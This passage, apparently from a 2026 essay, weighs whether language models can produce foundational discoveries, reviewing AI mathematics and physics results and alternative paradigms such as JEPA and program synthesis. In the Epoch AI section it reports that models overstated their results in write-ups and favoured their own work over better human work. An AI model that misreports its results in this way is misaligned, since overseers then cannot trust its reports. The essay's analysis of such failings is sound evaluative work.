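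Another method is to suppress a modern model's knowledge of a discovery and test whether it can make the discovery again. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) does this with well-known algorithms, giving the model different levels of hints. This lets researchers use more capable models and measure how much the hints help. Suppressing knowledge of relativity would be much harder, because it has left traces throughout modern physics, engineering and fiction.

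A question can give away the answer. The designers of the stricter procedure warn against this, but they suggest asking the AI to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, so asking why moving clocks run slow gives the AI half of special relativity. Similarly, asking a model why gravity resembles acceleration reveals which two things to compare.

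A grader who knows the later physics may also be too generous. A model trained on old books might say that light consists of particles, as Newton thought in 1704, and a modern grader could mistake this for Einstein's photon. Numerical predictions would be safer evidence. If a model with a 1911 cutoff says that the Sun bends starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, it may have copied Einstein's early paper. The full theory gives about 1.7 because space is curved too, and the model couldn't have copied that figure because no one had published it in 1911.

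### A test that almost nobody would pass

According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that passing the test would show superintelligence rather than AGI. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) asks what such a test implies about everyone else, and jokes that we can leave the thinking to machines because we have enough to do paying the rent.

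Musk's objection is right if the test is meant to show whether an AI has human-like intelligence. The test works much better for judging whether AI can produce new basic concepts, because that question is about a rare achievement.

The right comparison for a language model may be a community of physicists rather than one person. Einstein had help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann and competition from rivals such as Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, who was racing him to the equations of general relativity in November 1915. A company could likewise run thousands of copies of a model and let them criticise one another. But if one copy in 10,000 wrote down the right equations and a human judge had to pick it out, the judge would have supplied part of the discovery. Einstein's work included this kind of judgement, because he had to recognise that the theory he published in 1913 was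 wrong.

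## What AI's results in mathematics, physics and AI research show

In mathematics, picking the one right answer out of 10,000 takes little human judgement, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line. That is partly why so many of the striking AI discoveries of 2026 have been in mathematics.

As recently as February, leading mathematicians doubted that AI had much originality. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, told the New York Times that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea"; The Indian Express carried the article as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Lauren Williams of Harvard said in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" or at solving problems very different from those people had already solved. Both were stating a form of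 premise 2, limited to what AI had done so far.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood zeros, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always ½. If so, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly √x.

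On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a partial result showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ that is about 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis gives about 10¹². Until then nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The result was new, but it drew largely on existing ideas. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's paper includes a new sieve (a way of estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of primes) but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the paper uses many things "people had toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

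Six weeks later Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. Their argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the problem, which concerns how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov used the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, if a root that occurs twice counts twice. Suppose someone constructs a polynomial of degree d with a root repeated m times at each of the equation's N solutions. Then mN can't be greater than d, so

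N ≤ d/m

and more repetition gives a tighter limit. For the ordinary whole numbers, the difficulty is to find anything that behaves like a repeated root. The usual way to detect one is to take a derivative, and whole numbers don't have derivatives.

Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a chain of theta lifts that serves the same purpose as a repeated root. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude's chain has about √x theta lifts, or about a trillion when x = 10²⁴.

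*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the rest of the argument. The chain leads to an upper limit on an error in counting primes, which holds across certain long stretches of the number line. A zero with a real part above ½ would violate that limit, so there are none. Because zeros come in pairs symmetric around ½, there are none below it either.

Terence Tao had expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. This proof looks like a new connection, since Stepanov's argument and theta lifts both already existed. It could also start a new type of mathematics if people can use such chains to solve other problems. Keating's first impression was that the proof used something "completely different" from the familiar ideas in OpenAI's October result.

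Few people can judge the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis yet. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Computer checks accepted all 175,187 files of the proof (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). But Rubinstein's guide for human readers, already 265 pages long in late November, still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. The proof is getting easier to study. People soon cut it from 17 million lines to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

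Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison seems fair, because Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student and knew which simpler case was worth attacking. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a model and an expert can do together than of what a model can do alone.

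### New ideas and familiar ones

OpenAI's other October results involved much less guidance. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave one model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model got results on 372 of them, averaging about three hours of computation each. According to Leech and colleagues' summary, it completely solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days.

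Some of the solutions used known methods in surprising places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two very different problems, and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also mentions a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly.

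Amnon Shashua makes a stronger claim in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. He says a human mathematician would never have thought of using the tools with which Claude proved Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation, in November. Shashua runs an AI company that also works on mathematics, so he benefits if the subject looks important. Even if he is right, Claude used tools that people had already developed.

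The best candidate for a new concept is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the best known approximate methods. Proofs in this area typically need a code, which is a way of writing out a solution at such length that a checker can catch most errors by reading only a few symbols. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked towards a proof. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists use.

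Moshkovitz also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and she thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. But if she is right about the paper's code, a model invented a mathematical object that specialists had not considered, and Hairer's remark was out of date within eight months. The code is a small concept compared with Newton's gravity, because it has had only one use so far.

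A third case overturned an assumption shared by many computer scientists. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and theorists had assumed that no method could have a smaller exponent. They had made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of n places, which takes about n³ steps. They used both assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard.

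In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the running-time exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the method involves. The result matters because it refutes an assumption that was theorists' usual reason for thinking many other problems are hard. It resembles an anomaly in Kuhn's sense more than a new paradigm, because it doesn't provide a theory to replace that assumption.

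Most human research recombines existing ideas, and critics could say the same of most of these AI results. Riemann did something different in 1859, when he saw that a function of complex numbers could reveal how the primes are spaced.

### A third of the most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. A count like this is useful because examples chosen by enthusiasts can mislead.

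AI has mostly been proving the same kinds of statement that people prove, although sceptics had suggested that it was mainly good at finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find it by trying a huge number of cases, which would be little evidence of reasoning. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

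Such counts don't show whether a solution needed a new concept, but the model's failures might be more informative. It made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI tried, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not said which ones. If the failures were mostly on problems that experts think need a new theory, critics would have good evidence for premise 2. More attempts might solve many of the remaining problems if the failures were instead scattered at random.

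### Physics without a proof checker

A proof can show that a physical theory is consistent, but finding out whether it describes the world takes observation. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof by its AI that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time), which mathematicians had never shown. Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory since the 1970s to describe the strong nuclear force. The pure version contains the particles that carry the force but no quarks.

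The result solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half, still open in late November, is to show that the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had not given proper credit to the earlier human work that the proof rests on. So the AI completed a rigorous foundation for a theory that people had developed and physicists already trusted, and people had also done much of the groundwork for the proof.

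A month later, on 25 November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a more ambitious attempt, an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity. Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity, partly because the obvious ways of combining quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory give infinite answers. The preprint proposes a way to get finite ones for gravity in space without matter. The proposal reproduces the formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a known correction, and gives Einstein's equations at low energies. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran worked on the preprint extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and that OpenAI provided the computing power.

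OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind it. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems he attributed to the use of AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Defector concluded that the attempt failed to produce a realistic theory.

Recovering accepted results is a real test, and Einstein rejected equations in 1913 because he thought they failed it. But inventors who know the answers in advance can design a theory to pass, so Imre Lakatos gave credit for predictions of something new. General relativity predicted how far the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers checked that within four years. Quantum gravity is harder to test because physicists expect it to matter mainly at distances about a million billion times smaller than anything a particle accelerator can probe. An AI could therefore propose the right framework without being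 able to show that it was right.

### Inventing better ways to train AI

Training methods are easier to test, since anyone with enough computers can try one and measure the result. They also bear directly on whether current models could find the ideas AI research is missing.

In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated their results.

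Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty must lie in making an idea work, not just in thinking of it. One task with two models can't show how often AI would succeed at inventing methods in general. But it does show that the originality some mathematicians see in AI's proofs doesn't automatically carry over to a subject where the evidence is noisy and each experiment costs money.

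Epoch AI's November test of models on tasks from its own work points to similar weaknesses. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when measured against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem if many copies of a model are to criticise one another and keep only the best ideas.

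The evidence from algorithms is more favourable. OpenAI's October results include a method for multiplying large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with a previous best of about n^2.37. Training a transformer consists largely of matrix multiplication, so this is a new idea about the operation AI depends on most. Mowshowitz reports that nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. Still, the result suggests that models can invent methods when a proof can show whether they have succeeded, but do much worse when they have to interpret a set of experiments.

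### Whether this is still the current approach

The Riemann proof is written in Lean, which checks each step by fixed logical rules. If a language model can make discoveries only when it is joined to such a checker, Gary Marcus and others can claim some of the credit, because they favour neurosymbolic designs, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

The role of the proof checker varies. Google DeepMind built a hybrid system that combined language models with the checker Lean, and IO+ reports that it solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. But when OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems before Astra's release, the model found the arguments first and then translated them into Lean, according to the company's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*,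 so the checker only confirmed the ideas. Checkers also score attempts during training, but that is already part of the current approach.

Most of these results therefore support the current approach. But the most impressive models are unreleased, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic has changed the underlying design.

### Which version of the claim fails

In three years, the same general approach went from failing at five-digit multiplication to solving open problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades, through larger models, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Some critics have held that language models can only match fragments of their training data, and so can't reason through long problems that nobody has solved. That is now false for mathematics, which counts against premise 3 as well as premise 2, at least for this kind of reasoning.

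These results don't affect Yann LeCun's version of the argument, because no proof requires a machine to predict what will happen when it picks up a plate. They also don't refute Tom Zahavy, who doubts that a language model could have invented general relativity. A new code for one proof is far less than a framework that changes what a whole science tries to explain, and the nearest attempt at such a framework in physics has convinced few people so far.

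People also chose almost all the questions. For example, Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI gave its model a list of questions to work on. After OpenAI had earlier solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit similarly argues that mathematicians reward solved problems only as a stand-in for new understanding, and accuses OpenAI of exploiting this.

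CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, argues that current AI would not have known to ask the questions that led to compressed sensing. Patients used to have to lie still for half an hour or more during an MRI scan. In the mid-2000s, a few researchers developed this mathematics to build the image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary, and it now makes scans much shorter.

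That may be so, but nobody has properly tested it. Companies give models problems to solve because success is easy to measure. To test whether a model can ask good questions, researchers would have to let it propose its own problems, mix them with problems from mathematicians, and see some years later which ones people had found worth working on.

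## Proposed replacements, and whether they amount to a new paradigm

The fourth premise is that whatever supplies the missing ability will be a new paradigm, not an extension of the current approach. Critics of scaling have proposed several replacements, which differ greatly in how much of the current approach they would discard and how much they can already do.

### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

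Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022 to give machines a usable model of the physical world. A JEPA turns video into lists of numbers that summarise it and predicts only those summaries, so it doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree, as a video generator does.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the best-documented version at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hides parts of a clip. A network called the encoder summarises the visible parts, and a second network, the predictor, guesses the summaries of the hidden parts. The error, counted only over the hidden parts, is

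‖P(E(visible parts)) − E′(whole clip)‖₁

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that supplies the right answers. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences.

If the encoder gave every video the same summary, the predictor would always be right but would have learned nothing. Using a slow copy that the program doesn't adjust to reduce the error makes this collapse less likely. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) replaces such devices with a penalty that makes the summaries follow a bell-shaped distribution, so they can't all be the same. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

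To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot video to predict how an action would change the encoder's summary. Given a picture of the goal, the robot's software uses the predictor to test 800 random actions, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal's summary, and samples new actions near them. It repeats this ten times. The robot makes the resulting move, looks again and replans. Planning each move takes 16 seconds, compared with four minutes using the video generator Cosmos.

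In two laboratories that were not in its training data, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 attempts. Its success rate with a box was 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) later raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

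The researchers helped the robot by trying several camera positions until they found one that worked, and by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps for each pick-and-place task. The model also predicts each summary from its own earlier predictions, and Assran and colleagues list accumulating errors among its limitations. LeCun called language models doomed because of this same problem.

### How JEPA compares with language models

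Some studies have given the same tasks to JEPA systems and to systems built on language models. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used videos in which, for example, a ball rolls into a brick and either bounces off or passes through it. They asked language models whether each video was plausible, and measured a JEPA's "surprise" by its prediction error. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA Policy*, built a robot controller on a JEPA encoder and compared it with π0.5, a robot model built on a vision-language model.

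| Task | JEPA system | Language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a cook's next action within five guesses | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Spotting impossible events, simple scenes | 98.3% | 56.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Spotting impossible events, realistic scenes | 57.5% | 55.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Simulated robot tasks under changed conditions | 91.5% | 80.7% (π0.5) |
| Clearing a table with a real robot | 75% | 85% (π0.5) |
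| Racking saucers with a real robot | 85% | 50% (π0.5) |

The large advantage in the second row, where guessing would score 50%, seems to support LeCun, but it almost vanished in realistic scenes, where people scored 96.4%. More video may not fix this. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that V-JEPA 2, trained on 22 million videos and images, scored 52% on intuitive physics, while a version trained on a few hundred hours of video from children's head-mounted cameras scored 50%. This is a problem for LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old, which relies on how much visual data a child receives.

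The language models in these comparisons are old. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) found that the image-processing part of such a model often contained the relevant physics, but the language part failed to use it. That seems more like a fault in how developers join the two parts than a limit on what transformers can represent. Newer models do better at a related task, writing code that reproduces a video of a physical event. In *PhySimCode* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and two others far outperformed the ten models in the main study, though the researchers gave the newer models only ten examples.

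The robot results are closer than they look in the table. PRTS, a robot model with 5 billion parameters to the JEPA system's 0.9 billion, cleared the table in all 20 attempts and racked the saucers in 19. Zhang and colleagues' most useful experiment changed only the encoder. On simulated tasks under changed conditions, the success rate was 79% with the JEPA encoder and 46% with a video generator's encoder, which was trained to reconstruct images. That supports LeCun's view that reconstructing every detail is a poor way to learn about the world, although the two encoders also differed in size and training data.

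JEPAs can still fail for trivial reasons. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues had two JEPAs plan how to push a T-shaped block into place. Both succeeded about 51% of the time, but only 6% when the background changed colour. Researchers are also changing how JEPAs plan. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a JEPA together with a network that proposes actions, then uses the JEPA's predictions to evaluate and refine the proposals, so the search doesn't have to start with random moves.

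Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero also proved that one kind of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. The orbit-predicting transformers mostly failed to do this when researchers tested them for Newton's laws. But the proof requires the variables to follow a bell-shaped distribution and the training data to cover the possibilities evenly. When a simulated robot arm explored evenly, the model's summaries explained about 95% of the variation in the joint angles, but they never explained more than half when the arm had been pursuing a goal. The need for even coverage is a serious restriction, because most of what people and robots do has a goal.

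LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and set up AMI Labs to develop these ideas. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that it had no product or research results of its own at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting from fundamental research and would not have revenue in six months. He also predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

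### Learning without human text

David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton set out a different programme in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They want agents that act in the world for months or years, learn continually, and get their rewards from measurable results such as a student's exam marks or a patient's heart rate. People would no longer judge in advance which actions are good, so an agent could find strategies they would have rejected. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company pursuing this idea.

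The best evidence for the programme still comes from games. Danijar Hafner and colleagues built Dreamer, which learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes a long series of steps, without seeing a person play. It needed up to 100 million moves, or about two months of play at normal speed, and the researchers had made digging faster. Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4 in 2023, got as far as making diamond tools in one of three runs. It had two advantages over Dreamer. It wrote programs using ready-made commands instead of working from the image on the screen, and it started with knowledge from what people had written about Minecraft.

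That head start matters even more outside games, since an agent can't learn from its attempts unless some of them succeed. An agent that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token program once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, gave it no human examples of step-by-step reasoning, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Companies have adopted much of what Silver and Sutton recommend, but they still start with models trained on human text, which Silver and Sutton wanted to do without.

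### Networks combined with explicit rules

Gary Marcus expects reliable reasoning to come from neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network suggests ideas and a conventional program applies explicit rules without error. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is an example. Its symbolic part deduces everything that follows from a diagram, and if that doesn't solve the problem, a small language model suggests an extra point or line. On 30 olympiad geometry problems, GPT-4 alone solved none, the symbolic part alone solved 14, and the symbolic part with the language model's help solved 25.

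AlphaProof, from the same company, is harder to classify. A transformer reads a statement in Lean and suggests the next step. A search program explores the suggestions, Lean rejects invalid ones, and successful proofs become training material. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days.

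Marcus counts AlphaProof as a neurosymbolic success. Others reply that Lean only checks whether steps are valid, and that the network learned from experience which steps are worth trying. Both descriptions are accurate, but a later result is more relevant to the fourth premise. In 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the normal time limit and without Lean. The problems were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but explicit rules were evidently not necessary at that level. They are still valuable for checking a proof too long for anyone to read.

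### Searching for programs

François Chollet thinks a machine should handle a new task by writing a small program for it. If a short program reproduces every example of the task, it has probably captured the rule, so a few examples are enough. The machine can then store useful parts of the program for later tasks. In 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach, which they call program synthesis.

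The difficulty is that there are far too many possible programs to try them all. With 100 basic operations, there are 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. If a neural network can narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 59,049 programs remain. Chollet therefore wants to use a network's intuition to narrow the options, then run a precise search through those that remain.

The approach can be compared with language models on Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-1. In 2020 a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations scored 20%, while GPT-3 scored 0%. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This scored 43%, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. A few months later OpenAI's o3 scored much higher by reasoning at length. Chollet speculated that o3 was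 searching through programs written in ordinary language instead of code. If so, he was right that the puzzles require program search, but a transformer had learned to do it through reinforcement learning.

### Copying the brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects a larger break. He thinks most of the human brain, including the cortex, runs a general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing, while older parts such as the hypothalamus supply drives like hunger and curiosity. Researchers who worked out the learning algorithm could build a machine that picks up new skills quickly and keeps them. Byrnes doesn't think language models work this way or that scaling will change that.

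No such machine exists, so there is no score to compare. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, has a loosely similar inspiration. It uses a slow network for planning and a fast one for details. With 27 million parameters, it reportedly scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 34.5%. ARC Prize measured 32% on hidden puzzles and then replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, which did almost as well. Most of the benefit came from making the model revise its answer repeatedly. This doesn't count against Byrnes, whose proposed algorithm is quite different, but it is a reason to be careful with the word "brain-like", because a system can score well for reasons that have little to do with the idea that inspired it.

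### A layer on top of language models

A more moderate proposal keeps the language model and adds a layer to control it. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) compares the language model to an ocean full of fish and the missing layer to a net, and argues that critics have mistaken the ocean for the net. The layer would select relevant knowledge, check that the reasoning supports the answer, remember earlier commitments, and decide when to answer, revise or refuse.

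In one of Chang's experiments, every leading model he tested answered "8 − 3" with 11 after being given two examples in which a minus sign meant "add". The models could both add and subtract, and the two examples determined which operation they used.

Harnesses already do some of these jobs, and they can make a large difference, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Chang makes the stronger claim that further training can't supply the missing layer, because reasoning models only produce "fluent simulations of deliberation". That is hard to reconcile with models that find and repair mistakes in long, original proofs. If a simulation of deliberation reliably gives the same results as real deliberation, calling it a simulation doesn't support the argument that something is missing.

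*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) is less moderate and calls the limits of language models "architectural, not parametric". But one of its examples suggests otherwise. A method that lets GPT-4 explore several lines of reasoning and go back when one fails raised the model's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74% without changing its architecture.

### What would make a change a new paradigm

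The proposals change different things:

| Proposal | Network design | What training rewards | Main source of data | Learns during use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Mostly transformers | Predicting summaries | Video and robot actions | Not in V-JEPA 2 |
| Learning from experience | Left open | Results in the world | The agent's own actions | Yes |
| Neurosymbolic | Network plus explicit rules | Varies | Varies | Not necessarily |
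| Program synthesis | Network plus search | Programs that fit the examples | A few examples per task | Yes, by storing programs |
| Brain-like | New | Innate drives and prediction | The machine's own life | Yes |
| Coordination layer | Language model plus controls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Through saved records |

A new architecture is not a very good criterion for a new paradigm, though it is the most obvious one. Someone could replace the transformer with a network that keeps a running summary of the text it reads, train it on the same text, and get a very similar chatbot. LeCun would object to that chatbot for the same reasons he objects to current ones. Conversely, V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers.

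The survey *World Models* (2026) uses a new training objective as its criterion for a new paradigm. It calls JEPA a paradigm and describes a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. But language models also changed objectives, from predicting text to earning rewards, and few people in the field had to give up their existing ideas or methods. A new source of data is an even weaker criterion, since companies added images and computer code and no one called it a revolution.

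Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* tries to distinguish more carefully between extending the current paradigm and replacing it. Genewein and colleagues count long reasoning and tool use as part of the current paradigm, and better memory, continual learning and training in interactive environments as evolutions of it. Their examples of possible shifts include completely new architectures, pretraining by reinforcement learning, explicit world models, and chips that imitate neurons. By this division, proof checkers are part of the current paradigm, Silver's programme would be a shift, and LeCun's probably would be too.

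The report says there is fairly broad agreement that the current paradigm won't reach human-level AGI as it stands. It also says that some of the evolutions will be necessary. Genewein and colleagues can therefore accept the third premise while leaving the fourth open. For example, a model that kept updating its weights through continual learning would no longer fit the definition of the current approach, but they would call it an evolution.

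Their boundary depends partly on who is doing the work, because they classify a topic as an evolution if a large community already studies it with the biggest models. A radical idea could therefore become an evolution just by becoming popular. They also count networks that would replace attention altogether as evolutions, and they put learned and explicit world models on opposite sides of the boundary. Kuhn might not have minded the social part of this definition, since for him a paradigm belongs to a community, but it makes the fourth premise hard to test in advance.

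Another way to apply Kuhn is to ask what a laboratory would have to give up. When companies adopted reasoning models, they kept their pretrained weights, their engineers' skills and most of their tests. Proof checkers required even less change. Silver and Sutton ask for much more, because they would stop treating human text as the foundation and high scores on questions written by people as good evidence of progress. Their proposal comes closest to a new idea of intelligence, as the ability to get results over a long life rather than knowledge of what people already know.

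JEPA falls in between. LeCun rejects predicting raw data and wants machines to act by planning. But V-JEPA 2 uses transformers that were trained to fill in hidden parts of a huge internet dataset and then adapted with a little specialised data. Most of that process would be familiar to people who train language models.

With hybrid systems, we also need to distinguish the parts a system contains from the part that supplies the missing ability. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) connects a V-JEPA encoder to a predictor taken from the small language model Qwen2.5, and a third network turns the result into movements. If a later system of this kind could run a household, defenders of scaling would credit the language model and LeCun would credit the encoder. Keeping an old part doesn't rule out a paradigm shift, since Einstein kept Lorentz's equations. Researchers could find out which part matters by replacing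 each in turn. If the robot clears tables just as well with a much smaller language model but fails without the V-JEPA encoder, LeCun was right about what was missing, even though a transformer still handles the conversation.

### Why a better idea might go untried

A weak record doesn't show that an idea is bad. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines. Today's chips multiply large matrices very quickly, which is what transformers need. The same chips are much less suited to networks of artificial neurons that, like real ones, fire only occasionally.

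Money and tests can have a similar effect. A company that has spent billions on language models has good reason to prefer improvements it can add to them. Most prominent tests use text, code or images on a screen, where language models are strongest. World-model researchers also make their own progress hard to judge. Maes and colleagues found in *stable-worldmodel* that at least five projects had each written their own version of the same planning method, so small differences in code could look like better ideas.

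The usual reply is that the large companies are already exploring the alternatives. Silver did his best-known work at DeepMind, and LeCun developed JEPA over several years at Meta. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world". Investors are also funding the alternatives. According to Financial Express, World Labs, another company building world models, raised about $1 billion at around the same time as AMI Labs.

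This reply is convincing about whether anyone has looked at the ideas, but less so about whether anyone has tried them at scale. V-JEPA 2 has about a billion parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. But its developers have not yet shown the steady improvement with scale that persuaded companies to build larger language models. Going from 300 million parameters to a billion raised V-JEPA 2's average score on six recognition tasks by 1.5 points, and using eleven times as many videos raised it by one point. The same increase in parameters helped much more with anticipating what a cook would do next, adding 5.3 points. But when Zhang and colleagues gave their robot controller the larger version of the encoder, the controller did slightly worse under changed conditions. AMI Labs has the money to train a considerably larger model and see which of these results holds.

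## Past predictions, expert surveys and forecasts

Some people have predicted that scaling will fail, and others that it will soon be enough to produce human-like AI. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and both sides have made badly wrong forecasts. A wrong forecast damages the argument behind it only if the argument depended on that forecast, and several of these arguments didn't.

### Predictions of a limit

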